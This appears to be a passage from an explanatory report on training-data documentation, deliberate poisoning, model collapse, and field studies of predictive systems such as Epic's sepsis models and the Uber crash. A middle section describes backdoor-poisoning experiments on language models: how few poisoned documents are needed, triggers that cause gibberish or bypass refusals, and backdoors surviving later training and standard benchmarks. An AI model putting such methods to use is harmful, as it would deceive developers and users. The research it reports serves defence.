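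The laws require much less detail than a datasheet. AB 2013 requires only a high-level summary, and developers may give the number of data points as a range. Even so, xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it would expose trade secrets. Under the EU template, large developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they crawled, by amount of content taken. A publisher can use that list to find out whether a developer took its articles, but a hospital could hardly use it to judge whether a model will work on its patients' notes. The EU's separate data-governance duty for high-risk systems comes closer to meeting that need.

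Machine-readable formats have a different limitation, which is that they depend on what the uploader enters. Sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face can generate a Croissant file from those entries. If the uploader never stated where the data came from, as with the stroke and diabetes tables, the file can be valid but contain no provenance. If the uploader entered the wrong licence, software will copy the mistake faster than people did. A format makes missing information easier to detect automatically, but someone still has to supply the information and have another person check it.

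### Evidence that documentation helps

Most of the evidence concerns steps toward reliability. In an experiment by Karen Boyd (2021), machine learning engineers who received a datasheet with a problematic dataset raised ethical issues earlier and more often than those who did not. IBM reported that using the Data & Trust Alliance standards shortened its internal process for approving datasets. Both results are useful, but neither study measured whether the resulting models made fewer mistakes.

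Kapoor and Narayanan designed model info sheets to address leakage. Researchers who fill one in must answer 21 questions and argue that each type of leakage is absent. Kapoor and Narayanan say the sheets would have exposed the errors in all four civil war papers. That is plausible, but they already knew what the errors were. A researcher who wrongly believes that filling in missing values is harmless might say so on the sheet, and a reader would need the code to discover the mistake.

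Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues came closest to a statistical test in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*. They selected 30 highly cited AI studies from 2012, 2014 and 2016 and tried to reproduce the 22 for which they could obtain data and suitable hardware, spending up to 40 hours on each. They fully or partly reproduced 11. They succeeded with six of the seven studies whose original researchers had shared both code and data, and with five of the 15 whose researchers had shared only data.

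Gundersen and colleagues also recorded 20 types of problem, among which poor documentation of data stood out. In five studies the dataset named in the article did not match the version online, and in four the article did not explain how the researchers had divided the data for training and testing. Gundersen's team could not reproduce any of these studies. Poor documentation of code hardly mattered as long as the code was available.

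The result is only weak evidence, because with 20 types of problem and 22 studies, some types will correlate with failure by chance. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because ten of the 11 failures were studies that had not shared code. Working code usually shows how the researchers divided their data, so a missing description matters most when the code is missing too. Reproducing a result also doesn't show that it holds in use. If a model's test set contains duplicates, anyone who runs the same code on the same files will get the same inflated score.

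A direct test of whether documentation helps would give several teams the same dataset, but only a random half of the teams its full documentation, and compare their models on field data. Until someone runs such a test, the audits are the best argument for documentation. Developers would have known that their healthy scans came from children if the dataset had recorded the patients' ages, and a list of source collections would have revealed many of the duplicates.

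## Experiments with tampered and machine-generated training data

The audits of stroke and diabetes data checked for accidental errors. Data of unknown origin may also have been poisoned deliberately. Suppose a developer has ten million documents and knows that 9.9 million came from archives that only trusted staff can edit and 100,000 came from sites that anyone can edit. If the archives are secure, outsiders wrote at most 100,000 of the documents. Without records of where the documents came from, the developer would have to assume that outsiders could have written all ten million.

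Whether a limit of 100,000 is reassuring depends on how many harmful documents it takes to change a model. In earlier experiments, researchers usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%.

### A count instead of a percentage

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in what was then the largest experiment of its kind. The team came mainly from Anthropic (which develops the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. The largest models were trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

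The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, producing a total of 72 models.

The documents planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish using perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 means visibly worse text. Perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 in models of every size with 250 documents, but the attack did not succeed at any size with 100.

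In the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. An attacker who needed 0.1% of the same dataset would have to insert about 155,000 documents of that length. If an attack requires a fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage, developers can't protect larger models simply by training them on more clean text. A larger dataset also gives an attacker more places to insert documents.

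It also makes spot checks nearly useless. If the clean documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, roughly one document in 620,000 is poisoned. An auditor who reads 10,000 at random has less than a 2% chance of seeing one. The 100,000 unverified documents in the earlier example are only 1% of the collection, but they could include 400 times as many poisoned documents as the 250 in the attack.

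It is not entirely clear why more clean text doesn't dilute the effect. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution. The trigger is also rare in ordinary text, so training on more of that text may do little to weaken the model's learned response to the trigger.

The pattern held in two other settings. In the first, the researchers resumed training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. In the second, they fine-tuned a finished chat model (trained it further on a small set of examples) to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the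 backdoor. *SilentCall* (2026) also finds that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share when someone fine-tunes an agent, a model that can act through software tools. However, its backdoor needed several times more than 250 examples, so 250 is not a universal threshold.

The share still matters for a different kind of harm. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted larger fractions of the training text, without any trigger, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity was roughly

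$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share, and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. More clean text does dilute this general damage.

### Limits and later experiments

According to Anthropic's summary of the 2025 study, the pattern may not hold for models above 13 billion parameters or for more harmful behaviours. Producing gibberish is simple to learn, and earlier work had found it harder to plant behaviours such as writing insecure code. The study also left open whether an attacker could get the documents into the training data, because the researchers put them there directly, and whether the effect would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant, because they tested the pretrained models before that stage.

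One of these questions is how often inserted text would reach a training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, simulated the whole route from web page to training set without posting anything on real sites. They estimate that about 0.13% of attempted insertions would survive, because few pages accept text from outsiders and developers' filters discard most of the pages that do. At that rate, getting 250 documents into a training set would take about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automation.

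The other is whether a planted behaviour survives the later training, and here the results conflict:

- Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text and then turned them into agents using only clean data. The backdoor survived, and more strongly in the larger models.
- Graf and colleagues made models favour one company over a competitor, without a trigger. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and a model with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%.
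- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning, and a later round of clean training on people's preferences switched it off. The same kind of training made almost no difference in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

The conflict may be partly due to the difference in behaviours. Ordinary fine-tuning offers many chances to change a model's general preference, but its data seldom contains a rare trigger. Hu and colleagues also set the poison as a percentage and trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their experiment doesn't test whether a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough for more harmful behaviour.

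The poisoned models performed normally on standard benchmarks. After pretraining, the largest ones averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. This is the most worrying result for testing, because a developer who tests only for capability would see nothing wrong.

### Datasets that change after collection

The data a developer trains on may also differ from the data they checked. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, because the image files would be too large to distribute or would raise copyright problems. Each user downloads the images, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list, and by then a site may have a new owner who serves different content. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten such datasets and found that someone with a modest budget could have taken control of 0.02%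 to 0.79% of the images in each, and that older datasets were more exposed. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

Integrity checks guard against changed files. When maintainers index an image, they compute a cryptographic hash, a checksum that is practically impossible to match with a different file, and publish it with the image's address. The downloading software recomputes the hash and rejects the image if the two hashes differ. The maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted these checks after the researchers contacted them.

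A hash check rejects a good image if the site has merely resized or recompressed it. It also doesn't help if the content was already bad when someone collected it. For example, a snapshot of an encyclopedia that anyone can edit may preserve vandalism that moderators remove minutes later. Carlini and colleagues recommend waiting before adding new edits to a snapshot, so that it can include moderators' corrections.

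### How rare cases disappear from generated data

Training data can also stop reflecting the world without an attacker. Developers train new models on text and images from existing ones, sometimes deliberately and sometimes because the web now contains so much generated material. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) describes "model collapse", in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output and information about the original data is gradually lost, starting with rare cases.

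Suppose two of 1,000 descriptions of sick cassava plants mention a rare disease. A model learns every frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new descriptions, each with a 0.2% chance of mentioning the disease. The chance that none does is $0.998^{1000}$, or about 14%. Each later model trains only on the previous model's descriptions, so if the disease is missing from one generation, no later model can learn it. The chance that it has vanished is about 54% after five generations and 71% after ten. A disease that appears in 300 of the original descriptions would almost certainly still be there.

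Sampling alone causes this loss, and Shumailov and colleagues prove that if it continues long enough, every example in such a dataset will be the same. Real models add other errors because some cannot represent the data exactly, and training doesn't find the best version of those that can. Developers also often set models to prefer likely wordings, which plausibly removes rare ones faster.

To test the effect on language, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real articles, where lower is better. When later models were trained without any original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours. When each generation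 also received a random 10% of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

The main objection to research on model collapse is that developers rarely throw their real data away. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, responded to early work on collapse, including a 2023 version of Shumailov and colleagues' paper. They trained sequences of small language models on short stories. In some sequences, each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, and in others they were added to it. Test error rose steadily with replacement but stayed level or fell with accumulation. Accumulation also makes the dataset larger, so the researchers ran a control in which the data grew equally fast but was entirely synthetic. Performance still declined, though more slowly than with replacement, so the real data must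 have helped.

They also proved a version of this for linear regression. Let $e$ be the error that one round of fitting adds. After $n$ rounds of replacement the error is $ne$. With accumulation, the newest batch is only $1/i$ of the data in round $i$, and its noise adds about $e/i^2$, so the total stays below

$$e\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots\right)=\tfrac{\pi^2}{6}\,e\approx1.64\,e.$$

After ten rounds, that is $10e$ with replacement and at most about $1.55e$ with accumulation.

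The language experiments are less conclusive than the proof. The models had at most 125 million parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, at a kindergarten reading level. Such stories contain few of the rare facts and phrasings that collapse is supposed to erase. In a separate test with photographs of faces, error did rise slowly under accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

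The cassava example suggests why. If the developer keeps the original 1,000 descriptions, the two that mention the rare disease stay in the training data. But if each of ten rounds adds 1,000 model-generated descriptions and none of them mentions the disease, the share that does falls from 0.2% to 0.018%. A model trained on that mixture may do well on average and still miss the disease in the field.

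Much of the remaining dispute is about the definition of collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that keeps growing from one round to the next. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for a model that does much worse than one trained on the same amount of natural data. Accumulating data can stop error from growing each round and still leave a model much worse than one trained on natural data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating too much synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained on the real data alone.

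*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows, and an argument that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups. Both can be true, since a model that has stopped improving may still be very good. Researchers largely agree on the remedies, which are to keep past data or add fresh real data in every round, according to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025). The amount of real data needed is less settled. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) finds that stability also depends on the quality of the first model and on how the amount of data changes over time.

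It is unknown whether any of this has harmed commercial models. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on the creative economy, calls the published evidence mixed and adds that companies have mostly not disclosed how much synthetic text they filter out. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether a model avoided collapse because the risk is small or because its developer removed the generated text.

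### Uses and limits of provenance records

Provenance records help most before training, when a developer can still exclude data. A developer who knows the origin of each document can leave out files that fail an integrity check, limit how much comes from pages that anyone can edit, and keep generated text below a chosen share. Limiting generated text requires someone to have labelled it. Shumailov and colleagues say it is unclear how to track such text at scale, and suggest that the companies that build and deploy models share the necessary information. A developer could instead use only pages collected before chatbots became common, but those pages contain nothing about later events, which would create a different distribution shift.

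If a problem appears after release, developers can use provenance records to trace which models were trained on a suspect source. The signed log that the NSA and its partners recommend can narrow the search to certain sources and dates, though it doesn't identify which documents caused the problem.

The developer then has to repair the model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't confirm that the backdoor is gone. Graf and colleagues warn that the only remedy may be to retrain from scratch. That works only if the developer knows which data to remove and has kept clean copies of the rest, since a model retrained on the same data could learn the same backdoor.

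No record can prove that content is harmless. If someone poisoned a document before the maintainers computed its hash, it will pass every later hash check. A log may show that a file came from a trusted contractor's account, but the contractor may be dishonest, or someone else may have used the account. To find harmful content, someone has to examine the documents themselves or test the model for harmful behaviour, and a test can easily miss a backdoor unless the inputs include its trigger.

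## Studies of predictive systems in use

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Patients tend to do better if they get antibiotics and fluids early, so many US hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk from the records staff enter during ordinary care. One of the most widely used and closely studied examples is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its record-keeping software. Independent researchers have tested two versions of it on their own hospitals' patients.

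Epic released the first version of the model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation, it drew on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, such as laboratory results and medication data, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It updates the score every 15 or 20 minutes while the patient is in hospital. Staff receive an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

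### The vendor's figure and the hospitals' figures

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for this version, from tests at three sites. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled independent tests and found an AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The model therefore ranked about 65 in 100 pairs of patients correctly in the independent tests, compared with 76 to 83 in Epic's.

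The pooled figure covers 922,754 patients from only three studies. A study of nine hospitals in one network supplied 87% of the patients, and the other two studies took place at the University of Michigan. In the nine-hospital study, AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so the model was fairly useful in some hospitals and little better than chance in others. None of the 11 results that Patel and colleagues pooled reached the bottom of Epic's range.

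In one of the Michigan tests, with the alert threshold at 6, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. These figures imply alerts for about 18% of all patients. Healthcare Innovation adds that, of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183, or 7%, whom staff had not treated promptly.

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits in Houston. Sepsis followed 7.6% of the model's alerts within six hours. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after onset about half the time, and the median warning time was 0 minutes.

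Ostermayer and colleagues suspect that their mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from the patients in Epic's development data. That is plausible, but they compared only sepsis rates between groups, not the accuracy of the alerts. A hospital would also struggle to check whether its own patients resemble those in the development data, because Epic did not identify the three health systems that supplied it.

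### Suspected causes

Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across the nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. This may be because sepsis is harder to recognise in someone who is already very ill. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had the lowest AUROCs, 0.54 and 0.56. The two with the least sepsis, 4.0% and 4.8%, had the highest, at 0.72.

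Disagreement about the label is another likely cause. No single test confirms sepsis, so every study has to choose a definition and decide when the illness began. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. A study outside the meta-analysis used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83, at the top of Epic's range. It covered different patients, so the definition may not be the only reason for the high score.

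The most discussed possible explanation is the model's use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection. If an order raises the score, the model will appear to predict sepsis well while giving the doctor no new information. This resembles the leakage in the model that predicted high blood pressure from blood pressure drugs, except that the sepsis model has this information when it is in use, though too late to be of much help.

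Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the sepsis model's accuracy came from scores it produced after clinicians had started to act. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the highest score from each stay before a cut-off time, then moved the cut-off earlier.

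| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (which can reveal that organs are short of oxygen). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Using only scores from before these orders, the model did no better than chance. Its positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis) was 5%, about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

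Kamran and colleagues hypothesize that antibiotic orders were the cause, but this result does not prove it. Of the four signs, blood cultures made the most difference, with an AUROC of 0.53 for scores before a culture order, compared with 0.61 for scores before a fluids order. Becker's Hospital Review quotes Jenna Wiens, who led the research, as suspecting that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' suspicion of sepsis, perhaps unintentionally.

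Moving the cut-off earlier also leaves the model with less information. The median patient with sepsis had 79 laboratory and medication orders on record when they met the criteria, but only 22 at the first sign of treatment. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. With the earlier cut-off, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. On a rough reading, more than half of the drop in Epic's model came from having less data, recorded earlier, and the rest from its reliance on what clinicians did.

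Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of benefits to patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients whose clinicians had access to the alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who had usual care. Both findings can be true, because an alert may get a busy team to act faster even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, and a test of the scores alone would miss that benefit.

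### What the second version improved

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. Epic trained it to predict sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3, an international standard that requires suspected infection and worsening organ function. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that this standard did not exist when the company developed the first version. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

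*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. It covers 227,091 encounters at four health systems, starting when each system switched to the new version of the model. All four had tuned the model on their own data beforehand. To compare the sites, the researchers used the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

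| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded by the first-hour rule | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Median length of stay | 0.9 days | 1.25 days | 0.2 days | 0.2 days |

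Comparing these AUROCs with the pooled 0.65 for the first version would exaggerate the improvement. The four systems also ran the first version silently on the same patients, and its AUROC there ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, with a PPV of 7% to 14%. The second version did better at every site, which is strong evidence of a real improvement because the patients and the definition of sepsis were the same for both versions.

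The older tests mostly covered patients admitted to hospital, whereas Wong and colleagues included everyone seen in the emergency department. Many emergency patients go home within hours and are easy to rank as low-risk, so including them raises the AUROC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. AUROC was 0.89 across all 198,494 encounters, but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The lower figure is more useful to a hospital that wants alerts for its wards.

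The same effect may explain part of the difference between the four systems. The median stay at Emory and MetroHealth was about five hours, which suggests that many encounters were short emergency visits. Wong and colleagues offer a related explanation, which is that sepsis is simpler and easier to predict when it starts before a patient arrives than when it starts on a ward. More of the cases at Emory and MetroHealth began in the emergency department.

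### What the second version did not improve

The PPV was 13% to 26%, so 74% to 87% of flagged patients still did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth.

Even after local tuning, the same score did not mean the same thing at different hospitals, so one hospital cannot copy another's threshold. Michigan could catch 60% of cases with a threshold of 14, while Emory could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have had fewer false alarms but caught less than 60% of its cases.

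Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour unless the result of a complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much without it. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and about 54% at Emory. Staff may have recognised many of these patients without an alert, since they were already ill on arrival, but the model did not help to find them.

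The figures above also treat a whole hospital stay as one prediction, although staff receive scores throughout the day. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared per-stay and hourly evaluation on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. They report an AUROC of 0.86 per stay. They then tested, for each hour of a stay, whether the highest score of the past two hours predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. AUROC fell to 0.62 and PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

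Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates a model's performance. For a patient with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so earlier false alarms did not count. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, so that an early false alarm could mute a later correct one, AUROC dropped to 0.53.

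Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and found higher AUROCs, of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. The difference may be partly because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay and averaged the results, which kept the model from scoring higher just because most sepsis appears soon after arrival. Wong and colleagues still found that staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within four hours.

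The Boston hospitals used the second version without local tuning, yet its AUROC per stay was within the range of the four tuned systems. Tuning may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for ranking patients, but none of these studies compared tuned and untuned versions on the same patients.

### When the alert can influence the label

Alerts were live during Wong and colleagues' study and may have helped produce the labels that made them look correct. A patient counts as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 only if staff order a culture and antibiotics, and an alert could prompt those orders. The effect was probably small, because the study found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis and all four systems already had alerts from the first version.

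The two tests in which staff could not see the scores are reassuring, with AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86, within the same range. Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test on the new version. For Sepsis-3, AUROC did not fall when they counted only scores before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores before the first lactate order. Their conclusion that performance did not degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis is therefore generous. Still, the new version is clearly less dependent on treatment than the first, which did no better than chance in Kamran's test.

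The definition of sepsis still affects a model's measured performance. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions. AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. This 0.09 range is nearly as large as the difference between the best and worst of Wong and colleagues' four health systems. Two hospitals could report different results for equally good models because they define sepsis differently.

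These definitions may all miss the moment when a warning would be most useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, researchers gave 153 clinicians descriptions of eight real cases. On average, the clinicians would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model can therefore give a warning several hours before the label and still be too late to change treatment. In Dutta and colleagues' test, the median warning time at a balanced threshold was 3.4 hours.

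### A model that matched its vendor's figure

Predictive systems often become less accurate after release, but not always. The Epic Deterioration Index predicts whether a patient will die or need an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Patel and colleagues pooled seven studies of it, with 542,983 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.79, compared with an average of 0.80 in Epic's own tests.

One possible reason is that deaths and transfers are recorded events, so researchers disagree less about what to count. That can't be the whole explanation, because Epic's End-of-Life Care Index also predicts death, and its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.76. Even the Deterioration Index's AUROC varied widely around its average, from 0.63 among 500 COVID-19 patients to 0.85 at one of the Yale New Haven hospitals.

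### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness in people with diabetes. Google trained a model to detect it in photographs of the back of the eye. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2019 that, on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme, the model detected 97% of cases needing referral, compared with 74% for human graders.

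Clinics had difficulty using a deep learning system that detects diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the eye. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed staff at 11 Thai clinics in 2018 and 2019 for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Most of the clinics had no room that they could darken properly, so nurses often took photographs in poor light. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images it received in the first six months, including some with only slight blur or a dark patch.

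Google had designed the system to reject images that it might misread, which can protect its accuracy on the images it accepts. But patients with rejected images had to see a specialist under the protocol, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong, and the specialist could be far away. Slow internet connections caused further delays because the clinics had to upload each image for analysis. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. Beede's team later changed the protocol so that specialists reviewed the rejected images before deciding whether a patient had to travel.

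Later results were much better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk et al., 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the same images, at nearly the same specificity. The 2019 test, in which the system detected 97% of cases, also counted less severe disease, so the difference between the two detection rates does not measure a loss of accuracy in the field.

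In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant and colleagues (2025) checked the system's results for a sample of about 4,500 of the more than 600,000 patients it had screened in Tamil Nadu. Sensitivity and specificity for severe disease were both above 95%. The later studies suggest that the problems in the Thai clinics came mostly from lighting, internet connections and referral rules, rather than from the system's inability to recognise the disease in Thai or Indian patients. These studies measured diagnostic accuracy, so they can't show how many people kept their sight because of the screening.

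### From error rates to single events

Validation studies such as those on sepsis and eye disease can estimate how often a system is wrong and how much the error rate varies between sites, but they rarely explain individual errors. Wong and colleagues' figures don't show why the model missed a particular patient, and their explanations for the variation between sites are informed guesses.

Accident investigators recover logs and sensor data, interview the people involved and reconstruct one event in detail. They can often establish which design decisions contributed to it, but they cannot calculate an error rate from one event, and the system may have many other weaknesses that the event did not expose.

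### The 2018 Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019 as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

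The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, which was early enough to stop. The software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, so the software had no suitable prediction for what she was doing.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
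| 5.2 | Other object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other object | Alternately stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path |

Each change of classification made matters worse because the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as if she had no history of movement. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

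Even then the car did not brake at once, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to keep the car from reacting violently to false alarms. Uber expected the operator to step in, and it had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the computer was driving. The operator was looking at a phone and took the wheel only 0.02 seconds before the collision.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. The gap in the software was therefore only one factor, and a change in any of several others might have prevented the crash. When Uber later ran a simulation of revised software on the recorded sensor data, the software identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This supports the NTSB's account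 of the mechanism, though Uber ran the simulation itself and tested only a single crash that its engineers already understood.

### Robotaxi failures in 2025 and 2026

A less serious collision in Las Vegas in April 2025 also began with a wrong prediction about another road user. A car approached the road from a driveway as an empty robotaxi from Zoox, an Amazon company, drove towards it. According to Zoox, the robotaxi's software predicted that the car would pull out into the lane, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right. The car stopped at the edge of the road instead, and the robotaxi braked too late to avoid it. Nobody was hurt. Zoox paused its service, changed the software and recalled 270 vehicles. Its account explains clearly how the prediction led to the collision, but it comes from the company rather than an independent investigator.

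Knowing why a system fails does not show that a fix works. In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 robotaxis that could drive past stopped school buses with flashing lights and extended stop arms. It had already installed a software update in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 such incidents since the start of the school year, and it recorded more after the update. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The new incidents showed that the update had not fully solved the problem, but measuring how much it had helped would also require knowing how often the robotaxis stopped correctly before and after it.

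## Randomised trials with real users

In the Thai eye clinics, the lighting affected how many photographs the system could read. A chatbot depends even more on its user, who decides which symptoms to mention, how to describe them, when to stop, and what to do with the answer.

These choices create a distribution shift. Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions, in which a doctor has already set out the relevant facts. A real patient may mention a bad headache and a stressful week but not a stiff neck, so the mix of inputs changes. The same words can also call for a different answer, which is a concept shift. If an exam question doesn't mention a stiff neck, the patient presumably doesn't have one, but a real patient may have one and not know that it matters.

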